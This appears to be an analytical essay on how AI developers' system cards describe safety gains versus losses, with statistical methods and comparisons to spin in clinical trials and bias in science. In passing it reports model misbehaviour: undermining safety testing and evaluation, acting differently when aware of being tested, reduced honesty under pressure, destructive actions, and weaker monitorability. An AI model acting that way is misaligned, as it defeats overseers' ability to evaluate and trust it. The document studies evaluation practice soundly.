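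This is a good rule for deciding whether to release a model, because it gives the developer a reason to finish the investigation. It is less suitable for estimating whether models are improving. An evaluator who accepted every gain and assumed the worst about every loss would overestimate progress less than one who explained the losses away, but an evaluator who doubted only the gains would underestimate it. Mowshowitz's rule also applies differently to the hate score and the fabricated facts, because OpenAI had investigated the hate score but only speculated about the fabricated facts.

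Developers can keep investigating surprising results without biasing the comparison if they fix each fault for every model. Once OpenAI had found the translation problem, it could have searched all four models' responses for translation requests, including the responses that passed, and recomputed the whole row. This would still leave faults that make the new model look better, because those rarely cause an alarming score. To find them, developers need to run checks whether or not the result was disappointing.

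### Hiding which model is which

The most direct check is to take random samples of both passed and flagged responses from each model and mix them together. Reviewers then grade them without knowing which model wrote each response or what the automated grader decided. The developer uses the reviewers' grades to recompute all the scores, including those that had looked good.

Reviewers may recognise a model from its writing style. The developer can test this by asking them to guess which model wrote each response and seeing whether they do better than chance. A harder problem is that violations among passed responses may be rare. If reviewers read 300 passed responses and find three violations, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. In the example above, that could add between 0.2 and 2.7 points to the model's violation rate.

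Physicists have developed a related method called blind analysis. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended it to other sciences in a 2015 article in *Nature*. Before the analysts begin, someone else or a computer program alters the data, for example by adding a secret number to every measurement or scrambling the labels. The analysts look for errors and decide which data to exclude while they still can't tell whether a choice moves the result towards the answer they want. When they have finished, they undo the changes and report the result.

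To apply this to a system card, a program could label the two models A and B at random in each category. Staff would see that the models differed by 7.5 points in the hate category but not which had scored higher. They would investigate because the difference was large, decide how to treat the translation requests, and only then learn whether the decision had helped or hurt the new model. Staff would therefore investigate a 7.5-point gain the same way as a 7.5-point loss.

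Blinding would be harder to maintain inside an AI company than this suggests. Staff who have worked with a new model for weeks may recognize its outputs, and an urgent safety problem may require them to identify the model immediately. They may also discover a fault in the evaluation after learning which model is which. They should correct it, but they can publish the scores from before and after so that readers can see how much the correction changed the comparison.

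### Correcting for the grader's errors

Evaluators can also estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them mathematically. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this with a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the automated grader have marked. If the human marks are right, comparing the two shows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. For a flagged rate r, rearranging the earlier formula gives the true violation rate:

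v = (r − f)/(1 − m − f)

With the numbers used above, this is (0.0588 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.03), or 4%. The correction accounts for missed violations, unlike a review of flagged responses. The paper's confidence intervals include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test, whereas published results often include neither.

The correction can fail when evaluators compare models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies differences in the grader's accuracy across models as the main risk of using one calibration set for several of them. In the case of the translation requests, suppose both models have a true violation rate of 4%, but the new one translates more hateful passages, so the grader wrongly flags 6% of its acceptable responses instead of 3%. Its flagged rate will be 8.8%. Correcting this with the old model's error rates gives 8%, twice the true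 rate, so OpenAI would be right to reject the apparent increase in violations.

A separate calibration set for each model solves that problem if its responses resemble those in the test. If they don't, the correction can introduce a new bias that the paper's checks would not detect. The paper also finds that small calibration sets can make the corrected scores unstable. In the 4% example, if people had marked 100 acceptable responses and the grader had wrongly flagged three, f could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. The lower figure would give a violation rate of 7.1%, and the higher an impossible negative rate. Even with 2,000 acceptable responses, the corrected rate could be from about 3% to 5%, before allowing for uncertainty about missed violations.

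For small tests, it may be easier to skip the correction and have people grade every response from both the old model and the new one. With 300 prompts, they would read 600 answers. The decimals in OpenAI's tables suggest that several of its content categories could have only a few hundred prompts, or fewer.

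## How consistent is the pattern across developers and outside evaluators?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports many losses more plainly than Google or OpenAI did in the cases above, and it opened one alignment summary with a loss. But it has also cited a margin of error for a small loss and not for the small gain beside it. OpenAI's practice varies from card to card. Outside commentators on these cards believe losses more readily than gains, though they rarely have the data to check either.

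### Anthropic's alignment summaries

Anthropic's broadest alignment test is its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. In the September 2026 results, Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5, but slightly worse than the newer Opus 5. Anthropic could have led with either comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, opens the alignment summary with the "slight regression" from Opus 5. Anthropic added that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It didn't attribute any of these losses to chance or grader error.

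In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. It therefore counted uncertainty against the model, unlike a developer that dismisses a loss as within the margin of error.

The table below compares this summary with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, and its Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 cards. The overall verdict on Opus 5.5 comes from Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

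| Model | Overall verdict on alignment | Some of the losses Anthropic named | How it qualified them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Responses about suicide and self-harm | "Largely dealt with" by new instructions in the Claude app |
| Sonnet 5 | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures | Giving in to harmful developer instructions | "Minor" |
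| Opus 5 | "Most aligned model to date" on the audit | Slightly more factual hallucination than Opus 4.8 | More accurate overall |
| Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Misuse, honesty under pressure, net factual accuracy | Only the accuracy loss was "within error bars" |
| Opus 5.5 | Best audit scores to date | Single harmful requests, conversations about surveillance, election integrity | Only the election loss was "within the margin of error" |

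Anthropic used stronger words for Sonnet 5's gains than for its losses. It wrote that hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had "markedly improved", and that there were "a few minor regressions" elsewhere. Both descriptions may be accurate, because developers can fix large losses before release, so the losses they publish will tend to be small. To show asymmetric interpretation, a critic would need to find a gain as small as these losses that Anthropic didn't call minor.

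Anthropic discounts Mythos 5's losses in a different way, because it accepts that they were real. Its remedy was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation on claude.ai. That is a good reason to worry less about people who use claude.ai, but it doesn't protect people whose apps reach the model without that prompt. It also doesn't show that the new model is as safe as the old one, unless the old model took the same test with the same instructions. Anthropic found that such instructions helped both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better, so they might well have helped the older model too.

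### Margins of error for small losses

The clearest contrast in Anthropic's cards is in the summary for Opus 5.5. Anthropic wrote that the model's election-integrity results were "slightly lower" than Opus 5's but within the margin of error, and that it was "slightly more even-handed on political prompts". Anthropic mentioned the margin of error only for the loss. The gain may be statistically significant, but readers of the summary can't tell and will probably remember one gain and no loss.

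Two months earlier, Anthropic had introduced a new set of election tests and reported that Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. It did not mention a margin of error in that summary either. The difference in wording is fair if the July gain was much larger than the September loss, but the summaries give no figures for either change.

Anthropic made a similar remark about Mythos 5.1's answers to factual questions. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also more incorrect ones. Anthropic described its net score as slightly below Mythos 5's "(within error bars)" but ahead of all other Claude models'. Error bars are as relevant to the lead as to the deficit, although the lead may be large enough to make them unnecessary.

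Most of the losses in the Opus 5.5 summary have no such qualification. Anthropic wrote that the model gave harmless responses to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal drugs, and that it got worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests to agents among the models tested. Anthropic sometimes qualifies good news too. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons.

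Anthropic's reading of its influence-campaign test is harder to defend. The test measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation, so a high score is worrying. Anthropic runs it on a "helpful-only" version of each model, which lacks the usual safety training. In July, it reported that this version of Opus 5 was "well below" the capability needed to run such an operation by itself. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

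Saturation doesn't explain why a model reached the danger range, because a model at the top has still done everything the test required. The second reason is better, since real people may be harder to influence than simulated ones. In that case, a low score would be reassuring and a high score inconclusive, so Anthropic could justify treating them differently. But Anthropic doesn't say in its summary that the simulated targets are easier to influence. If they are harder to influence than real people, the low score in July was the less informative result.

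Three weeks later, Anthropic used the test to rank models again, writing that the helpful-only Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The first comparison is unfavourable and the second favourable, and Anthropic reported both without mentioning saturation. That treatment is even-handed, but a saturated test is poor evidence of a slight difference between two models that score near the top.

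### How launch posts choose their comparisons

The card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, so many people probably read only the launch post. Anthropic's launch posts present a more favourable selection of results than its cards do. The opening safety paragraph of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* says that the model has the best audit scores to date, is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse, and resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. It doesn't mention the low refusal rate for malicious requests. Anthropic introduces the list as "some of the improvements", so readers should expect only gains, and it links to the card for the rest. This is selective reporting rather than asymmetric interpretation, but it can leave readers with the same impression.

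A developer with several earlier models can also choose which one to compare with the new one. In its launch post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour was low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". In the card, it added that Mythos 5 was slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. The paragraph in the launch post leaves out that comparison, although a chart of overall scores accompanies it. With Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic put the less flattering comparison first.

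Some phrases hide losses by grouping gains with ties. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that the model "improves on or matches Sonnet 5 on most measures of alignment". If three of ten measures improved, five stayed the same and two got worse, the model would improve on or match its predecessor on eight. It would also fall short of or match its predecessor on seven, so "falls short of or matches Sonnet 5 on most measures" would be equally true. The sign-reversal check is easy to apply to this phrase because few developers would write the second version. Reporting separate counts of gains, ties and losses would take no more space.

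### OpenAI's more even reports

OpenAI's reporting was more even in November 2025 than in some of its 2026 cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes early measurements from A/B tests, in which some ChatGPT users receive the new model and others the old one. OpenAI warned that these estimates had wide error bars, because bad responses were rare and the tests were small. It then described its confidence in both gains and losses:

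| Measurement from live use | GPT-5.1 Instant compared with the October GPT-5 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking compared with GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Slight gain, low confidence | Slight gain, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Loss, low confidence | Gain, high confidence |
| Self-harm and suicide | No clear change, low confidence | Gain, low confidence |

OpenAI expressed low confidence in three gains and one loss. It acknowledged the "possible regression" in emotional reliance and promised to investigate it, instead of concluding that nothing had changed.

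On its standard content tests, OpenAI reported "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. GPT-5.1 Instant beat the August version of its predecessor on every test in the main table but did slightly worse than the October version on four. OpenAI reported both comparisons, though the August one alone would have shown only gains. It also reported a loss on self-harm prompts with images and said it was working on improvements. OpenAI did not dismiss any of these losses as statistically insignificant, though it dismissed losses that way several times the following year.

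OpenAI has put losses near the top of some later reports too. In July 2026, its summary of GPT-5.6's alignment began with the model's greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists decreased monitorability as one of seven main findings.

The monitoring loss may also affect one of the gains. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, more missed misbehaviour or both. Other tests in the overview support the first explanation, since Astra also respected security boundaries better and took fewer destructive actions in simulated workplaces. But a developer that reports a monitoring loss so prominently should also explain how much it could have contributed to the drop in flags.

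### What outsiders could and couldn't check

The strongest outside support for an industry-wide pattern comes from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers concluded that Anthropic had reported several safety losses "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found comparable losses in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and described the problem as common to frontier developers.

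The most serious loss Simula highlighted came from tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic had published in its own card. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The ratio is alarming, but Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. A gain reported only as "seven times less likely" would omit the same information.

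Simula's summary is itself selective about prompt injection. It lists weaker protection against these attacks as a loss. Anthropic had reported mixed results on agent safety, with Mythos 5 scoring between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. It also reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection test by Gray Swan. The summary, which presents only selected findings, omits this gain. A reader who saw only the summary would think the evidence on prompt injection was worse than it was.

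An outsider can have good reasons for believing a loss more readily than a high score. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5.4's score on the connectors test was too high for a realistic test, but still treated GPT-5.5's fall as evidence. Both judgements can be right when a test is saturated. Mowshowitz concluded only that GPT-5.5 was probably similar to GPT-5.4 or modestly worse, and OpenAI's later upward revision of GPT-5.5's score weakens even that conclusion.

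Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges the model's risk by "vibes", but that most of the resulting decisions are good. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low. Mowshowitz also accepted Anthropic's decision on biological weapons, but asked what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have found a reason to discount that score too.

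Outside testing often covers less than readers might assume. In the Opus 5.5 launch post, Anthropic wrote that METR and another evaluator had tested the model before release, and in the next sentence announced the record audit score. But METR (2026) studied whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and wrote that its summary did not attempt to assess the model's alignment. METR had access through Anthropic's API for ten business days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

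The arrangement for Mythos 5.2 was similar. METR (2026) published its summary in November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model. METR disclosed this, and also that it relied partly on information from Anthropic. It found the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. These evaluations are useful evidence about capability, but they can't confirm or refute Anthropic's alignment gains.

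In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, raises a possible problem with those gains. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could change how they behave. Anthropic estimates how often this happens with interpretability tools, which examine the model's internal activity. According to cheema, Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

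Suppose a model never misbehaves in the share a of transcripts where awareness of being tested shapes its choices, and misbehaves at a constant rate r in the rest. The audit would then measure a misbehaviour rate of r(1 − a). From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the measured rate would fall from 0.68r to 0.64r, or about 6%, without any change in how the models behave when they don't recognise a test. From Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, it would fall another 11%.

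Under these assumptions, awareness could therefore explain all of a small gain but little of a large one. The effect would be larger if the scenarios that models recognised as tests were mostly those in which they would otherwise misbehave. Awareness could also make measured behaviour worse, since a model that treats a situation as fictional may act less cautiously. Anthropic could estimate the effect by making scenarios more realistic and measuring how behaviour changes.

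OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, which removed one incentive to excuse bad results. But they mostly compared rival models rather than a new model with its predecessor, so the exercise provides little evidence of how outsiders treat gains and losses. Anthropic did report that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall as well aligned as its own models or better, which was unflattering to Anthropic.

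### Counting every gain and loss

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how system cards describe gains and losses. Simula compared whole documents, and the Future of Life Institute compared what developers had tested. The evidence for asymmetric interpretation therefore consists of selected cases, which may not be typical, because anyone who searches hundreds of pages for uneven wording will probably find some.

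Researchers could start by choosing a set of cards, such as every card the largest developers published over two years. They would record every safety metric that a card reports for both the new model and an earlier one, including those the text never discusses. For each metric, they would enter the old and new scores, the number of prompts if available, and whether the change was a gain or a loss.

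Some comparisons require two documents. For example, xAI's 2025 model cards give a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4 and 19% for the thinking version of Grok 4.1. Researchers would record the 12-point increase as a loss, then check whether xAI describes it anywhere. They would analyse such pairs separately, since the test might have changed between cards.

A second group would code the wording without knowing which changes were gains. Someone would first remove the scores and model names and replace words like "improved" and "regressed" with "changed". Anthropic's two remarks about Opus 5.5 would become "changed slightly, within the margin of error" and "changed slightly". The coders would then answer the same questions about each change:

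| Question | Examples of what would count |
|---|---|
| Does the text mention the change at all? | A sentence, a footnote or a place in the summary |
| How large does it make the change sound? | "Slight", "minor", "substantial", "markedly" |
| Does it give a reason to doubt the change? | Chance, grader error, a saturated test |
| Does it accept the change but play down its importance? | Low severity, a fix elsewhere, a comparison with an older model |

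Two people should code each passage independently, so the researchers can measure how often the two agree. Hiding the direction of each change won't always work, because a phrase like "mostly false positives" usually reveals a loss. The researchers could ask coders to guess the direction, then repeat the analysis using only passages where the guesses were no better than chance.

Researchers would mainly compare gains and losses of similar statistical strength. If developers doubted 40% of losses and 20% of gains, the difference might arise only because the losses were smaller or came from smaller tests. Dividing each change by its standard error would put the changes on a common scale, but this requires the number of prompts, which developers often omit. Without that number, researchers could compare gains and losses on the same test in different cards.

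To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, the count would need about 82 gains and 82 losses. Four tables in the GPT-5.5 card contain 17 changes in total, so ten cards of that size could be enough if gains and losses were equally common. The researchers would need more because developers reuse sentences, and nine Gemini cards with one template don't provide nine independent decisions about wording. The researchers should compare gains with losses within each developer's cards before combining the results, because a developer that writes cautiously about everything could otherwise distort the total.

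If developers doubted losses much more often than equally strong gains, the selected cases would be part of a real pattern, whereas similar rates would make them look more like isolated lapses. Either finding would describe only the wording of published reports. To compare how closely developers checked gains and losses, researchers would need internal records of which results staff rechecked, including checks that found nothing wrong.

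## Has the same habit been measured in other sciences?

Researchers in psychology and medicine have measured several parts of the habit. People rate a study more harshly when they dislike its conclusion, and biologists have questioned unexpected results far more often than expected ones. Clinical trial reports often present a disappointing main result as good news, and many trials test for side effects with too few patients to find them. There is less evidence that unequal scrutiny leaves people with false beliefs, because they sometimes criticise a result and still change their minds.

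### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known experiment works much like a sign-reversal check. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong views, half in favour and half opposed. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain why students trusted one finding more.

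The students rated the quality of each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty preferred the study that found deterrence, and opponents preferred the other one. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, repeated the experiment with 118 people online in 2014 and found a similar gap on each side:

| Average quality rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
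|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Difference | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −2.81 |

The 1979 experiment included only students with strong views, so we can't tell from the ratings whether each side was too hard on the unwelcome study or too easy on the welcome one, though either would be asymmetric interpretation.

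Lord and colleagues also asked the students how far their views had shifted, first after a card that gave only a study's finding and again after they had read about the study's method and its critics. After the first card, both groups reported moving with the evidence. Supporters reported moving 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards the death penalty after the study that found deterrence. After the other study, supporters reported moving 0.7 points away from it and opponents 0.9 points. After reading the details, supporters reported that both studies had moved them towards the death penalty, and opponents reported that both had moved them away.

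The extra detail seemed to give people more reasons to dismiss what they disliked. That would matter for alignment tests, since a developer can search thousands of responses for a fault. But this part of the result didn't replicate clearly, because in 2014 the two sides reported large shifts in opposite directions after reading the findings alone.

### Harsh ratings and changed minds

Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence pushes opposing groups further apart. Later researchers have disputed this conclusion much more than the finding that students rated the evidence unequally. The students estimated their own shifts in opinion, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that instead compared opinions before and after has found the groups moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent.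 Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and again found substantial bias in how people judged the evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even people who evaluate evidence without bias could move apart.

The original experiment also had no control group, because every student saw the same mixture of evidence. To fix this, Guess and Coppock ran a larger experiment in which they randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read different combinations of supporting and opposing studies. Among people without extreme views, each supporting study raised belief in deterrence by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about 0.24. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence.

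So people can call a study weak and still learn from it. Staff at an AI company might likewise blame the grader for a loss and privately become less confident in the model. But readers of the system card would see only the explanation and couldn't tell that the staff had changed their minds.

Ratings are also an indirect measure of scrutiny. In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez measured scrutiny more directly by watching how people responded to a medical test result. Those who received an unwelcome result took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. This behavior is closer to that of a developer who rechecks only a disappointing score.

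### Unexpected results in biology laboratories

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed recordings of 12 meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of those results contradicted their predictions.

When a result matched the prediction, the scientists typically went on to the next experiment. When it didn't, they looked for a cause, and at first they usually blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of them appeared again. The scientists then explained those results differently:

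| Explanation | First time (223 results) | After the result appeared again (84 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Something wrong with the method | 196 (88%) | 33 (39%) |
| Something wrong or missing in the theory | 27 (12%) | 51 (61%) |

The scientists had reason to be suspicious of odd results, so the first column is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. They said in interviews that experiments often go wrong, and 70 of the 154 results they followed up did not appear again. Fugelsang and colleagues argue that doubting an odd result at first can keep scientists from changing a good theory too early.

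The study can't show whether the scientists should have checked their expected results just as carefully. Some of those results might also have failed to reappear in repeat experiments, but nobody knows how many because the scientists rarely checked. Readers of an OpenAI card have the same problem when it describes a review of two monitorability losses but no review of the gain.

Fugelsang and colleagues then tested 32 people in a simulation. Participants read that a red pill either had a plausible effect on mood, such as raising serotonin, or acted only on bacteria with no direct link to happiness. They then saw 40 patient cases and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the pill caused happiness. In some sets the pill was strongly associated with happiness, and in others only weakly. Ratings were 2.03 points higher for the strong association than for the weak one when the explanation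 was plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when it was implausible.

With more cases, participants gave the surprising data more weight. The difference between the theories was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 cases but not after 40. That alone wouldn't prove that the bias had gone, just as a non-significant loss doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. But under the implausible theory, participants also distinguished strong from weak data more clearly as the cases accumulated, which is better evidence.

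Participants needed only a few cases to doubt an effect they expected, but more to accept one they didn't, so they weren't simply defending whatever theory they had read. According to Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, studies of famous scientists have found that some treated surprising data as leads to pursue, while others ignored them.

### Asymmetric attention

Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, uses the term "asymmetric attention" for rigorously checking surprising results but giving expected ones little scrutiny. One example is a paper that the statistician Andrew Gelman co-wrote about how US voters respond to candidates' economic policies. Five years after publication, an undergraduate trying to replicate the work found that one variable had the wrong sign. Gelman told Nuzzo that coding errors often produce ridiculous results, which prompt researchers to look for the mistake. This error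 produced reasonable results, so it was easier to miss.

Nuzzo cites the 88% figure from the biology laboratories as evidence that scientists are prone to this habit, but doesn't mention that after the unexpected results reappeared, most of the explanations concerned the theory. Someone who read only Nuzzo's account would think the scientists were more stubborn than they were.

Nuzzo also reports a 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, in which over a tenth of the p-values were wrong. Among errors large enough to change whether a result was significant, more than 90% favoured the researchers' expectations. Careless checking of welcome results could produce this pattern, but so could selective publication. If journals prefer significant results, they are less likely to publish a paper whose error made a real effect look non-significant.

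These studies measure more than one motive. Fugelsang and colleagues sorted results by whether the scientists had predicted them, while Ditto and Lopez compared welcome and unwelcome results. Staff at an AI company probably both hope for and expect an improvement, so either could lead them to recheck a loss. A very large gain could help distinguish the two, because evaluators who recheck results they didn't expect would want to check it, while those who recheck only unwelcome results might not.

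### Spin in clinical trials

Clinical trials provide better counts of published wording, because researchers normally name one main outcome for each trial. If a new drug doesn't beat the comparison treatment on that outcome by a statistically significant margin, the trial hasn't shown the benefit it was designed to detect. Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that still emphasises a benefit or distracts readers from the main result, whether or not the writers meant to mislead.

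Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006. In 72 of them, the main outcome was clearly identified and not statistically significant. Two readers checked each of these with a standard form and found spin in 18% of the titles, 58% of the conclusions in abstracts and 50% of the conclusions in the main text. In 17 abstracts, the conclusions discussed only how well the treatment worked.

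With only 72 reports, the true share for abstract conclusions could be from about 46% to 70%. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* cites spin rates of 67% for the main texts of 93 cardiology trials and 56% for 116 psychology and psychiatry trials. These studies may have judged spin differently, so the figures aren't a reliable way to rank the fields.

*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer. In 20 of them, the researchers used optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". In five, they claimed without adequate support that two treatments were equivalent. This is the closest match to calling a new model "on par" with the old one after finding no significant loss.

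Spin can influence expert readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, researchers gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials whose main results were not significant. The clinicians had written, run or reviewed trials themselves. Half of them, chosen at random, received versions rewritten to contain spin, and they rated the treatments as more beneficial than the other half did. An evaluator could run the same experiment on system cards by giving readers identical scores with either neutral or reassuring text.

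A non-significant benefit can therefore sound like a near success. Nuzzo mentions a statistician's collection of more than 500 phrases that researchers have used for such results, including "flirting with conventional levels of significance". But researchers also make the opposite mistake of reading a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The University of Oxford, announcing a *PNAS* paper on this mistake, said it occurs in about 50% of research papers and conference presentations. That figure is rough and doesn't separate benefits from harms.

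Hewitt, Mitchell and Torgerson (2008) warn in *Heed the data when results are not significant* that writers and readers can overemphasise or underemphasise non-significant results. Researchers who want a treatment to succeed have reason to overemphasise such results when they suggest benefits and underemphasise them when they suggest harms.

### Side effects that miss significance

An adverse event is any medical problem that a patient has during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Phillips, Hazell and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed how 184 drug trials in four leading medical journals handled such events. Researchers typically choose a trial's size to detect the hoped-for benefit, which often leaves too few patients to detect harms. Yet in 47% of the trials, the researchers ran significance tests on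 adverse events. Only a fifth gave a confidence interval for any difference between the groups.

In one of the trials, 14 of 84 patients taking the drug clopidogrel had an adverse event, compared with 19 of 87 taking a placebo. The rate was 5.2 percentage points lower in the drug group, with a 95% interval from 17 points lower to 6.6 points higher. The researchers correctly concluded that there was no significant increase in adverse events, but Phillips and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed.

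By the standard formula, the trial would have needed about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.2-point difference. With its actual group sizes, it would have had the same chance of detecting an increase only if the adverse event rate on clopidogrel were at least about 41%, nearly twice the placebo rate. If OpenAI's extremism test had 53 prompts, the "not statistically significant" result for GPT-5.5 was nearly as uninformative.

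Phillips and colleagues don't recommend believing every apparent harm. A trial can record more adverse events than it has patients, and if researchers test dozens of kinds of event, some will differ between treatment groups by chance. Only three of the trials that tested for harms adjusted for this. The review's recommendations include running fewer underpowered tests and discarding less information, since most trials counted only whether a patient had an event and ignored repeats.

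The reports also omitted details that would help readers judge the explanations. When a patient falls ill during a trial, someone has to decide whether the drug was responsible. In 164 of the 184 reports, the researchers didn't state who made that decision, and only ten reports mentioned an assessor who didn't know which treatment the patient had received. Google's reviews of flagged responses omit the same details.

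Journal articles sometimes leave out harms. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* compared the published articles on 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs with the results listed on the US government's trial registry. All 68 registry entries reported how many patients had died, even when none had, but 14 of the articles didn't. Omitting a result is different from interpreting a reported harm generously. In a *Trials special series* editorial, Phillips and Cornelius (2025) wrote that the analysis of harms had changed very little over the previous decade, while other aspects of trial design had advanced quickly.

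There is good evidence in medicine of both spin about benefits and weak testing for harms, but the two main reviews looked at different sets of trials. Boutron and colleagues didn't examine how the same reports treated harms, and Phillips and colleagues didn't count spin about benefits. Neither review shows that the same researchers judged benefits and harms by different standards.

### Applying the findings to AI models

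Counting spin as Boutron did would be harder in system cards. The trial researchers had named a main outcome, so two readers could agree that a trial had failed on it. A system card may report dozens of safety scores without ranking them, so a developer can reasonably emphasise any of several results. Reviewers of the COVID-19 trials could also compare the articles with the registry. Outsiders usually have only what the developer chose to publish about its internal tests, and no regulator examines the full results as drug regulators examine trial data.

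The difference in statistical power between benefits and harms in medicine only partly applies to model evaluations. Gains and losses on the same test are measured with the same number of prompts, so the test can detect both equally well unless the scores are near the ceiling. But a developer may measure a model's abilities with thousands of questions and some kinds of unsafe behaviour with fewer than a hundred. If it applies one significance threshold to both, it will detect small gains in ability and miss much larger losses in safety.

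Model evaluators also have an advantage over medical researchers because they can give both models exactly the same prompts, whereas most trials give each treatment to different patients. They can also repeat many tests in hours at little cost. The biologists in the 2004 study had to run new laboratory experiments to find out whether unexpected results were real, and they still followed up about two-thirds of them. A developer that suspects a loss is due to chance can usually rerun the test on both models before publishing that explanation.

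Rerunning a test won't reveal a fault that affects every run. A grader that mistakes translations for hate speech will probably do so again on the same prompts. The biologists sometimes changed the method when they repeated an experiment, and an evaluator could likewise use a different grader or new prompts.

Biologists also run control experiments whose outcome they already know, so an unexpected outcome points to a problem with the method. An unchanged older model can serve the same purpose in a model evaluation. If its score jumps, as GPT-5.2's score on nonviolent illicit behaviour did between OpenAI's March and April cards, the test has probably changed. Staff who ran this control for every release could catch a faulty test even when it made the new model look good.

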